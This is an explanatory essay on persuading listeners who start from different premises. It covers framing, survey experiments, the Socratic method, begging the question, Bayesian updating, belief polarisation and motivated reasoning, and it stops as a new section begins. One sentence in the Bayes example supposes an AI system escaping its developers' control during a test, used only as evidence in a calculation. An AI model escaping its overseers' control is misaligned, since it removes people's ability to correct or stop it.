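# Persuading people who start from different assumptions

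## What does it mean to start from an audience's premises?

Persuasion means deliberately changing what people think by communicating with them, while they keep some freedom to refuse. Druckman's *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (2022) uses a similar definition and traces the study of persuasion back to Aristotle. A recurring piece of advice in this tradition is to begin from what the listeners already believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) describes a classification of arguments, descended from Aristotle, that includes rhetorical arguments, which start from opinions the audience accepts and aim to win it over to some course of action. Modern teaching material gives the same advice, such as the University of Pittsburgh's guidelines for making arguments, which include starting from places of agreement.

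Suppose a critic of a large technology company tells a man who believes in free markets that the government must break the company up, because private power on that scale is wrong in itself. He thinks a firm that grew by selling people what they wanted has done nothing wrong, however big it gets, and he doesn't worry about power that customers can end by leaving. The critic describes how many people use the company's products and how much money it has. He agrees with all of it but doesn't change his mind. They have hardly discussed the break-up, because they disagree about her premise about private power.

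An argument consists of a conclusion and the premises that support it. A premise here means a statement that an argument relies on but does not prove. The critic states two: that the company holds private power on a vast scale, and that private power on such a scale is wrong in itself. She also needs a third, that breaking companies up is the right cure for this wrong, but she leaves it unstated, as people usually do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who argues in order to persuade is plausibly inviting the audience to infer the conclusion from the premises. The listener accepts the critic's first premise but rejects her second, so her argument gives him no reason to accept its conclusion.

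The audience is whoever the speaker hopes to persuade, who may not be the person she is talking to. If they are on television, she may be trying to persuade undecided viewers, so it matters much less if the other person rejects her argument.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a premise good enough to use. *Designing Premises* (2002) lists three standards they have proposed: that the premise is true, that the audience accepts it, or that it would be reasonable to accept. The old advice to start from the audience's premises concerns the second standard. The critic's premise about private power may well be true, but it is no use to her in this conversation if her audience rejects it. A speaker can also go wrong by using a premise that everyone in the room accepts but that is false.

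Framing is a looser idea. It means choosing which consideration to put first in a message without changing the position it argues for. The critic could still demand a break-up but lead with prices, or with the small firms that the company has shut out of its market. Starting from an audience's premises is a narrower kind of framing, because the leading consideration must be one the audience already accepts.

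A simple model of opinion shows what there is to work on. In the version that Druckman describes, a person's attitude to a proposal is a weighted sum:

Attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃ + …

Each v is the person's judgement of how well or badly the proposal does on one consideration, and each w is how much that consideration counts for him. The weights add up to 1. Here are some invented numbers for the listener, with each v on a scale from −100 (firmly against the break-up) to +100 (firmly for it).

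| | Prices and choice | Property rights | Private power | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −10 × 0.6 | −50 × 0.4 | +100 × 0 | −26 |
| If he comes to think a break-up would cut prices | +60 × 0.6 | −50 × 0.4 | +100 × 0 | +16 |
| If private power comes to matter to him | −10 × 0.4 | −50 × 0.3 | +100 × 0.3 | +11 |

The listener already fully agrees that breaking up the company would reduce private power. He gives reducing private power a weight of zero, though, so this belief adds nothing to his support for the policy, and more evidence about the company's size won't change that. People don't carry such figures in their heads, and the model is only a simplified way to keep track of their reasons. But it separates changing what a listener thinks a policy would do from changing how much he cares, two tasks that speakers tend to confuse.

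### Disagreement over facts, values and trust

A speaker and an audience with opposing assumptions disagree about facts, values, or whom to trust. A method that helps with one kind of disagreement is often useless for another.

The critic and the listener disagree about facts. She believes that the company buys promising rivals in order to close them, and that customers pay more as a result. He believes that new competitors appear all the time and that prices are as low as they have ever been. Both want cheap products and open markets, so to persuade him she needs evidence he would accept. If she has it, she can use it to argue about the "prices and choice" column of the table, to which he gives most of the weight.

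In the actual conversation, the two disagreed about values. He accepted her description of the company but denied that power of that kind is wrong in itself. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca separated the starting points of argument along this line in their *New Rhetoric* of 1958. ICAR's *Values 1*, a reference page from a French research laboratory, explains that agreements about the real cover facts, truths and presumptions, while agreements about the preferable cover values and their order of importance. Contradictory factual statements cannot both be true, but opposed value judgements can both be justified, and people who hold both values can only rank them. The critic can therefore defend her value directly, which is slow, or look for a value he already holds that leads to the same conclusion, such as fair competition. Arguing for a position from moral values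 that its usual opponents hold is called moral reframing, and whether it works has to be tested by experiment.

A dispute about trust can look like a dispute about facts. Suppose the critic produces a report showing that the company hid rivals' products from its customers. The listener cares about fair competition and would change his mind if he believed the report. But it comes from a group that has campaigned against big business for decades, and he assumes the group found what it was looking for. A longer report from the same group won't help, but a different messenger might, perhaps an economist he has read and liked, or a retailer who lost her business. Evidence he can check for himself might also help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the force of an argument depends partly on how people judge each other's knowledge and trustworthiness. His suspicion isn't a mistake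 in reasoning, because a witness's interests are relevant whenever an argument rests on the witness's authority, and most people have to take most claims about technology companies on somebody's authority.

Listeners do not say whether they are disputing a fact or a value. A man who says "your figures are wrong" may be protecting a value he would rather not defend aloud. The critic can ask him whether he would support the break-up if the figures were right. If he says no, the figures were not the obstacle. If he says yes, she can ask whose figures he would believe. Some words also mix fact and value. "Monopoly" sounds like a description, but many people hear it as a judgment, so two people can agree on a company's exact market share and still disagree about whether to call it a monopoly. According to ICAR, the line between fact and value itself depends on an agreement between the parties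 to an argument, which they can withdraw.

### How strong is the claim?

The traditional advice rests on a claim about arguments that ignore the audience's premises. In its strong form, the claim is that these arguments fail, either leaving the audience's views unchanged or backfiring, which means moving the audience away from the position they argue for. In its weak form, the claim is that a different message for the same conclusion would have moved the same people further.

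The weak form can hold when the strong one does not. The critic's speech about private power might shift a roomful of free-market believers slightly in her favour, while a speech about competition would have shifted them more. Advocates often talk as though the strong form were obvious, but they would mostly be satisfied with the weak one if the speech about competition did enough better to justify writing it. How much better it would do is hard to guess without testing. The weak form can also fail, because the best case for a policy may rest on premises the audience doesn't hold, and an argument without them may be unconvincing.

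The two forms also need different tests, and much of the confusion about persuasion comes from using evidence for one to support the other.

### How researchers measure persuasion

The effect of the critic's message on the listener is the difference between his opinion after hearing it and the opinion he would have had at the same moment without hearing it. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2020) uses the standard notation, in which Y(1) is the first opinion, Y(0) is the second, and Y(1) − Y(0) is the effect. Nobody can observe both opinions, because the listener either heard the message or didn't.

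Random assignment avoids this problem for groups. Researchers recruit 2,000 people who believe in free markets, for example, and randomly choose half to read the message. The other half, the control group, reads nothing or something unrelated. Because the split is random, the two halves are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about. Everyone then rates their support for the break-up from 0 to 100. If the readers average 34 and the control group 30, the message's effect, meaning the gap between the two averages, is four points. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, regards about five points as normal for a newspaper opinion piece or a video advertisement. A four-point effect could mean that every reader moved by four points, or that one in ten moved by forty and the rest did not move.

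When researchers do this in a questionnaire, it is called a survey experiment. A field experiment is a randomised study done in everyday life, such as on doorsteps.

That design with two groups is enough to test the strong form of the claim. Researchers give the private-power message to people who deny its premise and see whether the gap is zero or negative. The weak form needs a third group, which reads the competition message, and far more people, because the gap between two messages is usually much smaller than the gap between a message and nothing. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a study needs about 560 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of five points, by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a one-point difference between two messages takes about 14,000 in each. A small study that finds no difference between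 two wordings is therefore weak evidence that they work equally well, and a large difference in a small study may be due to chance.

The result also depends on which question the researcher asks. The listener might come to agree that the company overcharges and still oppose the break-up. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, call beliefs dynamically constrained if changing one changes a related one, and they warn that this need not happen. A researcher who asks only about the premise can record a success on a question that the critic did not much care about.

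Most survey experiments record changes in people's answers minutes after they read a message, so they don't show whether those changes last. To find out, researchers have to survey the same people again days or weeks later, including the control group. Coppock estimates that, on average, a third to a half of the original effect remains after ten days. If that is right, a campaign that reports a six-point gain from a same-day survey should expect a gain of two or three points ten days later, unless it repeats the message.

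Even if the listener moves from 30 to 45 on the scale, he may never sign a petition, write to his representative or vote any differently. Druckman says behaviour also depends on how firmly people hold the attitude, what others around them do and expect, how easy the act seems, and how they feel. A message can even raise support for a cause while making people less inclined to do anything for it, for example by reminding them how little money or time they have to spare.

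Campaigns often ask people whether a message convinced them, because asking is cheap and needs no control group. The question has two versions, and neither is reliable.

One way to measure persuasion is to ask people whether they changed their minds. In 2017 a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29 per cent answered "more likely". On Graham and Coppock's reading, those voters were using the question to say that they backed Moore anyway, not that the allegations had made them like him more. Similarly, a free-market believer asked whether the critic's speech changed his view will be tempted to reply "yes, I'm even more against it" when he only means that he is against it.

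The other version has people rate how convincing, strong, and well argued the message is. A rating can reflect good prose, or agreement with a conclusion the reader already held. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cautions that a reader can rate a message as very persuasive in principle without changing their stance.

Imagine two leaflets for the break-up and an audience split evenly between supporters, whose support stands at 80, and free-market believers, whose support stands at 30. Supporters rate the leaflet on private power nine out of ten and believers rate it five, for an average of seven, but it changes nobody's support. Everyone rates the leaflet on competition six, and it moves the believers from 30 to 36, an average effect of three points across the whole audience. A campaign that chose by ratings would print the first leaflet, even though only the second had any effect.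 People may also dislike a message, rate it poorly and still move a little towards its position. Coppock thinks scholars have often taken dislike of a message as proof that it failed.

Druckman agrees that people's ratings of how convincing they find a message are no better than a coin toss at showing which of two messages will persuade more. If a campaign or research group uses these ratings to compare wordings in a message test, the winner may be the wording that best pleased people who already agreed.

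## Why can a sound argument leave its audience unmoved?

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Neither property depends on who is listening, so the critic's case for breaking up the company could be sound and still fail to persuade the free-market believer. Persuasiveness always involves a particular listener. Aristotle writes in *Rhetoric* that a statement is persuasive "because there is somebody whom it persuades".

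### Arguing from the listener's own answers

The purest version of the old advice is Socratic questioning, in which the questioner draws conclusions only from the other person's answers. In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, Socrates says he needs just one witness, the man he is arguing with, who is Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric. Polus thinks that suffering injustice is worse than committing it, but he says that committing it is more shameful. Socrates gets him to agree that whatever is more shameful must be either more painful or worse. Committing injustice is clearly not more painful than suffering it, so it must be worse. Polus has granted every premise and admits that the conclusion follows, but he never seems to believe it, and he soon calls the conclusions Socrates draws from it absurd.

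Callicles, who has been listening, thinks Polus agreed that committing injustice is more shameful than suffering it only because he was embarrassed to say what he really thought. Without that answer, the argument fails.

Questioning people reveals what they are willing to say, which may differ from what they believe. In *The New Rhetoric* (English edition, 1969), Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca treat question and answer mainly as a way to secure agreements that the speaker can use later. They recall an American factory owner who spent a whole day asking his workers' representatives for their objections and listing them on a blackboard. Anyone who raised a new objection afterwards risked seeming to argue in bad faith. This is a good way to impress onlookers, but it is less effective at persuading the person being cornered.

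In *Topics*, his handbook of debate, Aristotle recommends a gentler method for ordinary conversation, which is to find out what most people think and argue from their own opinions rather than someone else's. By accepted opinions he means those held by everyone, by most people, or by the most eminent philosophers. This rule is looser than the Socratic one, because a premise can satisfy it even if the listener rejects it. If most of the country distrusts very large companies, the critic's premise meets Aristotle's standard, but she still won't persuade this listener, who doesn't share that distrust.

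In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle gives two reasons why reasoning fails with ordinary hearers. It may be too long for them to follow, or it may start from premises that nobody has proved and few people believe. He favours the enthymeme, a short argument that leaves out whatever the audience can add for itself. To show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown for a prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games, since everyone knows what the prize is there. But the speaker can't see what the hearer adds. A critic who argues for breaking up a company may leave out the premise that a breakup is the right cure, and a hearer who distrusts governments may instead assume that they usually make things worse.

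Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca built their theory on the claim that argumentation is "in its entirety, relative to the audience to be influenced". In one of their examples, a maid is alarmed because there will be eleven people for lunch, which she thinks is bad luck. Her mistress, who is in a hurry, replies that thirteen is the unlucky number. This settles the matter faster than explaining why superstition is foolish would have. An argument can also backfire when the speaker misjudges the audience. In another of their examples, someone recommends a measure because it will reduce social tension, which turns everyone who would like to see disturbances against it. These listeners fully believe the factual claim, so better proof of it would only make things worse.

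The old name for arguing from what the listener concedes is *argumentum ad hominem*, which Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguish from personal attack. They think philosophers should avoid arguments that carry weight only with particular groups, and should address the "universal audience", meaning all reasonable people as the speaker imagines them. In contrast, the American philosopher Henry Johnstone argued from the 1950s on that every valid philosophical argument is *ad hominem* in the old sense. He reasoned that a philosophical position also determines what counts as evidence, so a critic has no neutral facts to point to. For example, a materialist, who thinks that only matter exists, will take a vision of the soul as evidence about the brain. The critic can therefore only show that the position fails by its own standards.

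This seems more plausible for complete philosophical systems than for most people's opinions. A man with a free-market outlook also has views about roads, hospitals and firms that have cheated him, and he has probably never tried to make them all consistent. A critic can therefore use some of his views to argue against others.

### How far do the premises commit a listener?

People are usually more or less sure of a premise, and simple probability shows what follows. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one premise is false can't be greater than the sum of the chances that each of them is. So, if a listener's doubt about a premise is 1 minus his confidence in it:

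Confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − (doubt about premise 1 + doubt about premise 2 + …)

A listener a little milder than the man in the example might be 90% sure that the company holds private power on a vast scale, but only 30% sure that such power is wrong in itself. Together these premises entail that the company's power is wrong. His doubts of 10% and 70% add up to 80%, so the premises require him to be only 20% sure of that conclusion. If the critic argues from fair competition instead, the same listener might be 90% sure that the company buys rivals in order to close them, and 90% sure that doing so is wrong. His doubts then add up to 20%, so he has to be at least 80% sure that the company has done wrong.

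Neither argument has reached the break-up yet. For that the critic needs her unstated premise about the cure, to which this listener gives 80%.

| Argument | Factual premise | Moral premise | Break-up is the right cure | Least confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private power: the company's power is wrong | 90% | 30% | not needed | 20% |
| Fair competition: the company has done wrong | 90% | 90% | not needed | 80% |
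| Private power: the government should break it up | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| Fair competition: the government should break it up | 90% | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The figures in the last column are minimums. The listener may be much surer of a conclusion for reasons that the critic never mentioned. The figures are also calculated for the worst case, in which his doubts about the premises never overlap. For example, if he treats the first two premises about private power as independent of each other, his confidence that both are true is 27% instead of 20%. The formula still shows why a long argument can fail with a friendly audience. If a listener is 95% confident in each of ten premises, his confidence in the conclusion can be as low as 50%, and with twenty premises it can be as low as zero.

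A listener who is sure that the conclusion is false can reason backwards and reject one of the premises. Suppose the milder listener is 95% sure that there is nothing wrong with the company's power. His other opinions require him to be at least 20% sure that there is, so he has to change something, but logic doesn't determine what. He may reason that the company does hold vast power, that there is nothing wrong with its position, and that power on that scale therefore can't be wrong in itself. This argument is as valid as the critic's, and the same formula applies to it. His doubts about its two premises are 10% and 5%, which add up to 15%, so he should be at least 85% sure that her moral premise is false. He was 70% sure before she spoke, so her argument has moved him further from her premise without any lapse in logic on his part.

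Callicles did much the same when he disowned the answer that Polus had given. A listener can do this to any valid argument, but it is harder with some than with others. To reverse the argument from fair competition while still accepting its facts, the listener would have to go from 10% sure to at least 85% sure that buying rivals in order to close them is fine. Most people would find it easier to think a little less of the company or to dispute the facts. A premise is therefore good for persuasion if the listener would be more reluctant to give it up than to give up his opposition to the conclusion, which is a stricter test than whether he agrees with it when he hears it.

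### Begging the question

*Una definición pragmática de la falacia de petición de principio* (Vilaró, 2010) sets out a puzzle about why anyone bothers to state a valid argument. The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as its premises taken together. A listener who accepts the premises should therefore already accept the conclusion, and one who rejects them gains nothing from the argument.

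The philosopher Frank Jackson developed an answer in his 1984 paper *Petitio and the Purpose of Arguing* and his 1987 book *Conditionals*. As Davies explains in *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects* (2008), Jackson holds that people put forward valid arguments for two purposes. One is to show the listener what his beliefs already commit him to. In Jackson's example, someone wonders who was the best tennis player of 1982. He believes it was whoever won both Wimbledon and the US Open, and he knows that Connors won both, but he needs a friend to put the two together.

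The other purpose is to convince. By asserting her premises, the speaker implies that she has evidence for them and invites the listener to rely on it. When the critic says that the company buys rivals in order to close them, the listener learns that someone who has looked into the matter thinks so. How much weight he gives this depends on what he thinks of her, and Aristotle came close to calling the speaker's character the most effective means of persuasion. Relying on the speaker's evidence works less well for values. As far as this listener can see, the critic's only evidence that private power is wrong in itself is that it seems wrong to her.

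Vilaró doubts that arguing has two purposes. Jackson had argued that even perfectly logical people, who had already drawn every consequence of their beliefs, would still have reason to argue with one another. Vilaró replies that a deduction could teach them nothing, because they would already believe its conclusion. That is true when an argument only draws out what its audience's beliefs already imply, but Jackson's point was about evidence. Two perfect reasoners may know different things, so one can learn from the other's premises.

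Jackson uses the purpose of convincing people to explain begging the question. Language Log's *Begging the question* traces the English phrase to a series of misleading translations of Aristotle, who was talking about assuming the conclusion. Basu (1986) points out in *A Question of Begging* that Aristotle gave two accounts of the fault, one for scientific arguments and one for arguments from general opinion. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca think it is a fault only in the second kind. "It is raining, therefore it is raining" is valid, so the mistake must lie in expecting it to persuade somebody. They discuss a courtroom speech by the Athenian orator Antiphon, in which the defendant says that he deserves pity because punishment is for the guilty and pity is for the unjustly accused. He leaves out the premise that the accusation against him is unjust, which is what the court has to decide.

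On Jackson's account, an argument begs the question if anyone who doubted its conclusion, or at least "anyone sane", would not count what the speaker offers in support of its premises as evidence. Suppose a company's lawyer argues that the company is honest because it says so in its own report on its conduct. People who doubt the company's honesty would expect a dishonest company to publish the same report, so the report gives them no evidence that the company is honest.

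By Jackson's test, though, the critic doesn't beg the question even when she is talking to the one man who rejects her premise, which is an awkward result. Her argument passes because it could convince the many sane people who doubt that the government should break up the company but think great private power is wrong, and have never connected the two. Other philosophers look at the actual listener. In *Begging the Question*, David Sanford says we usually judge the charge by the beliefs of the person, or the sort of person, to whom the speaker directs the argument. Vilaró's example is the argument that God has every virtue and is therefore benevolent. It begs the question against an atheist, but it may help a believer who has come to doubt God's benevolence after reading about harsh punishments in the Bible, since other passages can persuade her that God has every virtue.

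Jackson's restriction has some merit. If a speaker were at fault whenever her listener rejected a premise, a stubborn listener could put any speaker in the wrong just by refusing to believe her, however good her evidence. But Sanford's version is more useful to an advocate preparing a speech, because she wants to know whether her listeners will have a reason to change their minds, not whom to blame if the speech fails.

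### Adding to what the audience accepts

A speaker is not limited to the opinions her audience already holds. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca say that a speech also establishes premises, and that the audience has changed somewhat by the end.

The critic can defend her moral premise by asking the listener what he dislikes about government power. If he says that people can't escape it, she could describe a shopkeeper who makes nearly all her sales through the company's website and has nowhere else to sell. If this raises his confidence in her premise from 30% to 60%, the least confidence he can have that the company's power is wrong rises from 20% to 50%. Perfect evidence about the company's size would only have raised it to 30%. Her defence also has premises, so at some point she has to reach something he accepts, which may be far from where they began.

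The critic can also bring facts that her listener didn't know. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca note that a statement counts as a fact only while nobody in the audience disputes it, and that it is easier to defend when the parties agree on how to check it. So before she shows him her documents, the critic would do well to ask what would convince him that the company bought a rival in order to close it.

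A speaker can also try to change how much something matters to a listener. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca retell a Chinese story about a king who sees an ox on its way to sacrifice, pities it, and orders his servants to take a sheep instead. He admits he did this because he could see the ox and not the sheep. The king learned no new fact and adopted no new principle. A retailer who tells the audience how she lost her business may affect them in the same way, by making something they would already have agreed with matter more to them.

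## Can the same evidence push two reasonable people in opposite directions?

The same evidence can push two reasonable people in opposite directions without either making a mistake. A fact supports a conclusion only through a premise about what the fact indicates. Listeners who reject the speaker's values may disagree about that premise too, so presenting them with new facts can be less safe than it looks.

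Suppose Nora and Sam each think there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is dangerous. Then the CEO of a large AI company publicly warns that the technology could end in catastrophe. Nora assumes that CEOs mostly speak up when they have seen something alarming. She puts the chance of such a warning at 60% if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't. Sam thinks companies warn mainly to advertise how powerful their products are, and that a CEO who had seen real danger would often keep quiet for fear of regulators and lawsuits. He puts the chance at 30% if the danger is real and 50% if it isn't.

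On Nora's assumptions, the danger is real in 20 of 100 situations like this one, and the chief gives a warning in 60% of those, which makes 12. The chief also gives a warning in 20% of the 80 situations without danger, which makes 16. Nora has heard a warning, so she is in one of these 28 situations. The danger is real in 12 of them, so her estimate should rise to about 43%. On Sam's assumptions, there are 46 situations with a warning and the danger is real in only 6 of them, so his estimate should fall to about 13%.

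Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is the general form of this count. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then:

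New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Nora's likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, and Sam's is 30/50, or 0.6. A ratio above 1 raises confidence in the claim, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves confidence unchanged, as with the company that vouches for its own honesty in its report. To convert odds back into a probability, the odds are divided by one plus the odds.

Later, an AI system escapes its developers' control during a test, and an inspector whom Nora and Sam both trust publishes the records. They both think such an escape is four times as likely if advanced AI is dangerous as if it isn't.

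| | Start | After the warning | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.25 (20%) | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 (43%) | 0.75 × 4 = 3 (75%) |
| Sam | 0.25 (20%) | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 (13%) | 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 (38%) |

The chief's warning reduced Sam's support for the cause, but the test records raised it above where it started. Evidence that both sides interpret the same way can help an advocate persuade people when a speaker they distrust cannot. It doesn't bring Nora and Sam closer together, though. Her odds are five times his both before and after the test, and the gap between their probabilities grows from 30 points to 37. Closing that gap would require settling their disagreement about why companies issue warnings.

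### Distrust is not enough

A low opinion of company chiefs isn't enough to explain Sam's reaction. The textbook *Statistical Inference for Everyone*, from XYZ Homework, works through an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes in which a Mr N claims on television that a common drug is unsafe. Three viewers agree that he would certainly say so if it were true, but they differ over how likely he would be to say it about a safe drug. The first puts this at 1% and goes from 90% sure that the drug is safe to 8%. The second puts it at 99%, also starts at 90%, and hardly moves. The third puts it at 30%, already doubted the drug, and goes from 10% to 3%. None of them becomes more confident that the drug is safe. They are all certain that Mr N would announce a real danger, so the likelihood ratio for "unsafe" can't fall below 1.

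*Converging and diverging views* (Stults, 2009) quotes Jaynes, who points out that viewers of the evening news learn only that a reporter claimed something happened. He says scientists reach agreement quickly because they seldom suspect each other of deception, whereas in politics people suspect almost everyone. According to Jaynes, a claim has the opposite of its intended effect if the listener thinks deception is more probable than the claim.

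That condition is too loose. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and thinks the speaker is equally likely to be honest, asserting it only when it is true, or to assert it either way. Hearing the claim should still raise her estimate to about 18%. A reader who commented on Stults's page similarly objected that even a deceitful opponent is slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true, because being caught in a falsehood would hurt the opponent.

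So Sam has to believe that a chief has more to lose by issuing a true warning than a false one. He could be wrong, and an advocate can argue with him about it. A warning is harder to explain as advertising when it comes from a chief who asks for expensive rules on her own company, or from an engineer who gives up his shares to speak.

### Which disagreements can survive shared evidence?

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when people who reason by Bayes' rule can move in opposite directions. They assumed that two people agree on how the facts of a case are connected and differ only in how probable they think those facts are. If the evidence depends only on the disputed claim, both people have the same likelihood ratio, so they must move the same way. They can diverge only if something else also affects the evidence without acting through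 the claim. For example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is. For Nora and Sam, the other factor is companies' motives.

The same structures that allow evidence to move two people apart also allow it to move them towards each other, with one becoming more confident and the other less. Anyone who thinks the second kind of movement can be reasonable must therefore accept that the first can be too.

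Conflicting evidence can push two reasonable people in opposite directions even when both trust the source. In another of the paper's examples, a patient has one of four diseases, two of class L and two of class Y, and the treatment depends only on the class. A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. Dr A gives the L diseases 5% and 30% and the Y diseases 25% and 40%, so she is 65% sure of class Y. One test result names the disease she gave 5%, and a second names the one she gave 40%. Only one can be right, so she mostly discounts the less likely one, which makes her about 82% sure of class Y. Dr B, whose starting probabilities are the mirror image of hers, sees the same two results and goes from 65% to about 82% sure of class L.

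When Jern and colleagues simulated problems with an extra factor, drawing the probabilities at random, between about 5% and 12% of the simulated pairs diverged, so such cases aren't extremely rare.

All of this concerns what a rational person could do, which isn't evidence of what people actually do. Jern and colleagues gave 417 online participants a version of the doctors' problem, arranged so that under Bayes' rule some should become more certain of their diagnosis, some less certain, and some neither. At least half of those who should have become less certain did so. When the researchers first asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% of those who should have become more certain did so, compared with 22% of those who should not have changed. Without that question, the most common response among those who should have become more certain was to become less certain. So participants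 were responding to the logic of the problem, but many got it wrong, and the diseases were made up, so nobody had feelings about them. The paper also offers Bayesian accounts of older experiments on subjects such as the death penalty, but only as possibilities that those experiments can't rule out.

Nora and Sam could also tell each other their probabilities. If she says 43% and he says 13%, each learns something, because the other's figure reflects what the other knows. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people's probabilities must be equal under two conditions. The first is that they have common priors, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. The second is that their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's figure, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

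Aumann illustrates this with two people who know nothing about a coin and so treat every possible bias as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, and the one who gets tails puts it at one third. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to a half. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough, but they can keep revising and reporting until the figures match.

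The proof divides what is common knowledge between the two people into the different situations that one of them might be in, given her private information. Her probability for the event is common knowledge, so it must be the same in every one of these situations, and her average across them is that same probability. The same is true for him. Both averages are the probability of the same event, given the same common knowledge and the same priors, so the two people's probabilities must be equal.

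Nora and Sam both started at 20%, but to have common priors in Aumann's sense, they would also have had to agree, before seeing any evidence, on how often companies warn of dangers that don't exist. If Sam's view of companies comes from ten years in marketing, it rests on information he could share with Nora, and talking should bring them closer. If it rests on no information, the theorem gives no reason to expect them to get closer. The economist John Harsanyi thought rational people could never differ unless they had different information. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities, but he didn't think this settled the question, since each may suspect the other of bias.

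Economists often defend the assumption of common priors by arguing that people who watch the same events for long enough will come to agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, found this defence weaker than it looks. They imagine two people who see the same endless series of signals, each pointing for or against a claim. If both are certain how often each signal would appear if the claim were true and how often if it were false, their opinions converge. If they are even slightly unsure, they will still learn exactly how often each signal appears, but may never agree on what that frequency means. For any starting model, some form of tiny uncertainty leaves them substantially and permanently apart, although each is nearly sure that he will learn the truth himself.

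The two people stop agreeing if the uncertainty gives enough probability to very surprising frequencies, but they still agree if the probability of such frequencies falls as fast as it does in a bell curve. Their opinions can stay close for a long time before they separate.

One of the paper's examples shows how evidence can change in meaning as it accumulates. Radioactive residue at one site suggests that a country has a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites looks close to proof. If inspectors find it everywhere they look, they will start to suspect that their instruments are faulty. Likewise, if AI companies issued a steady stream of warnings, Sam would learn much more about how often they warn than about why.

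### The rival explanation

Perhaps Sam doesn't want to worry about AI, and the theory about advertising gives him a reason not to. Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) describes two kinds of goal that can motivate reasoning. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and tend to think more carefully. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and, without realizing it, search their memories for beliefs and rules that support it. Kunda also stresses that they need a justification that could persuade a dispassionate observer, so strong evidence often forces them to accept conclusions they dislike.

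Kunda acknowledges an old objection to research on motivated reasoning, that people might draw self-serving conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believed. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) call this the observational equivalence problem in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. People usually already believe what they want to be true, so motives and prior beliefs both predict that they will be harder on unwelcome evidence.

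Asking Sam what he would have thought had the chief said nothing can distinguish the explanations. By his own figures, silence had a 70% chance if the danger is real and a 50% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 1.4, so silence should have raised his estimate from 20% to about 26%. If he says that silence would also have reassured him, because a company that saw a danger would have mentioned it, then nothing the chief did could have worried him. Jern and colleagues call this inevitable belief reinforcement, and it is provably inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

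Before the chief speaks, Sam's two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely he thinks each is, average exactly 20%. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that standard Bayesian assumptions always require this, so nobody reasoning that way can predict which direction their own opinion will move on average. Yet people often can. For example, someone who moves to a strongly conservative town may have a fair idea of where her politics will drift. Dorst concludes that the standard assumptions are wrong and that predictable polarisation can still be rational, but anyone who keeps those assumptions has to call it irrational.

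Another test changes what people have at stake but not their information. A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on what anyone hopes, so paying Sam for an accurate forecast shouldn't change his ratio. Hutmacher and colleagues report that incentives for accuracy reduce the bias somewhat. This favours Kunda's explanation, though payment may just make people think harder.

Researchers can also measure the belief and the wish separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto, who asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy, some without knowing what it had found. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to biased judgements. But a participant may say that a policy works because he wants it to, and then the measure of belief partly reflects the wish.

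If Sam passed all of these tests, his reasoning would be consistent, but his opinion could still be poor. Hutmacher and colleagues note that weighing new evidence against old is sound only if people got the old evidence in a reliable way, and people largely choose which sources to trust. If Sam learned all he knows about AI companies from writers he picked because they made him feel clever for not worrying, then by following Bayes' rule he will carry that mistake into how he judges everything he hears next.

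## Do people reject evidence against their own side?

Nora and Sam could hear the same warning and reasonably disagree more afterward. Experiments can test whether real people often do this, and researchers have widely cited one, on 48 students, as proof that they do.

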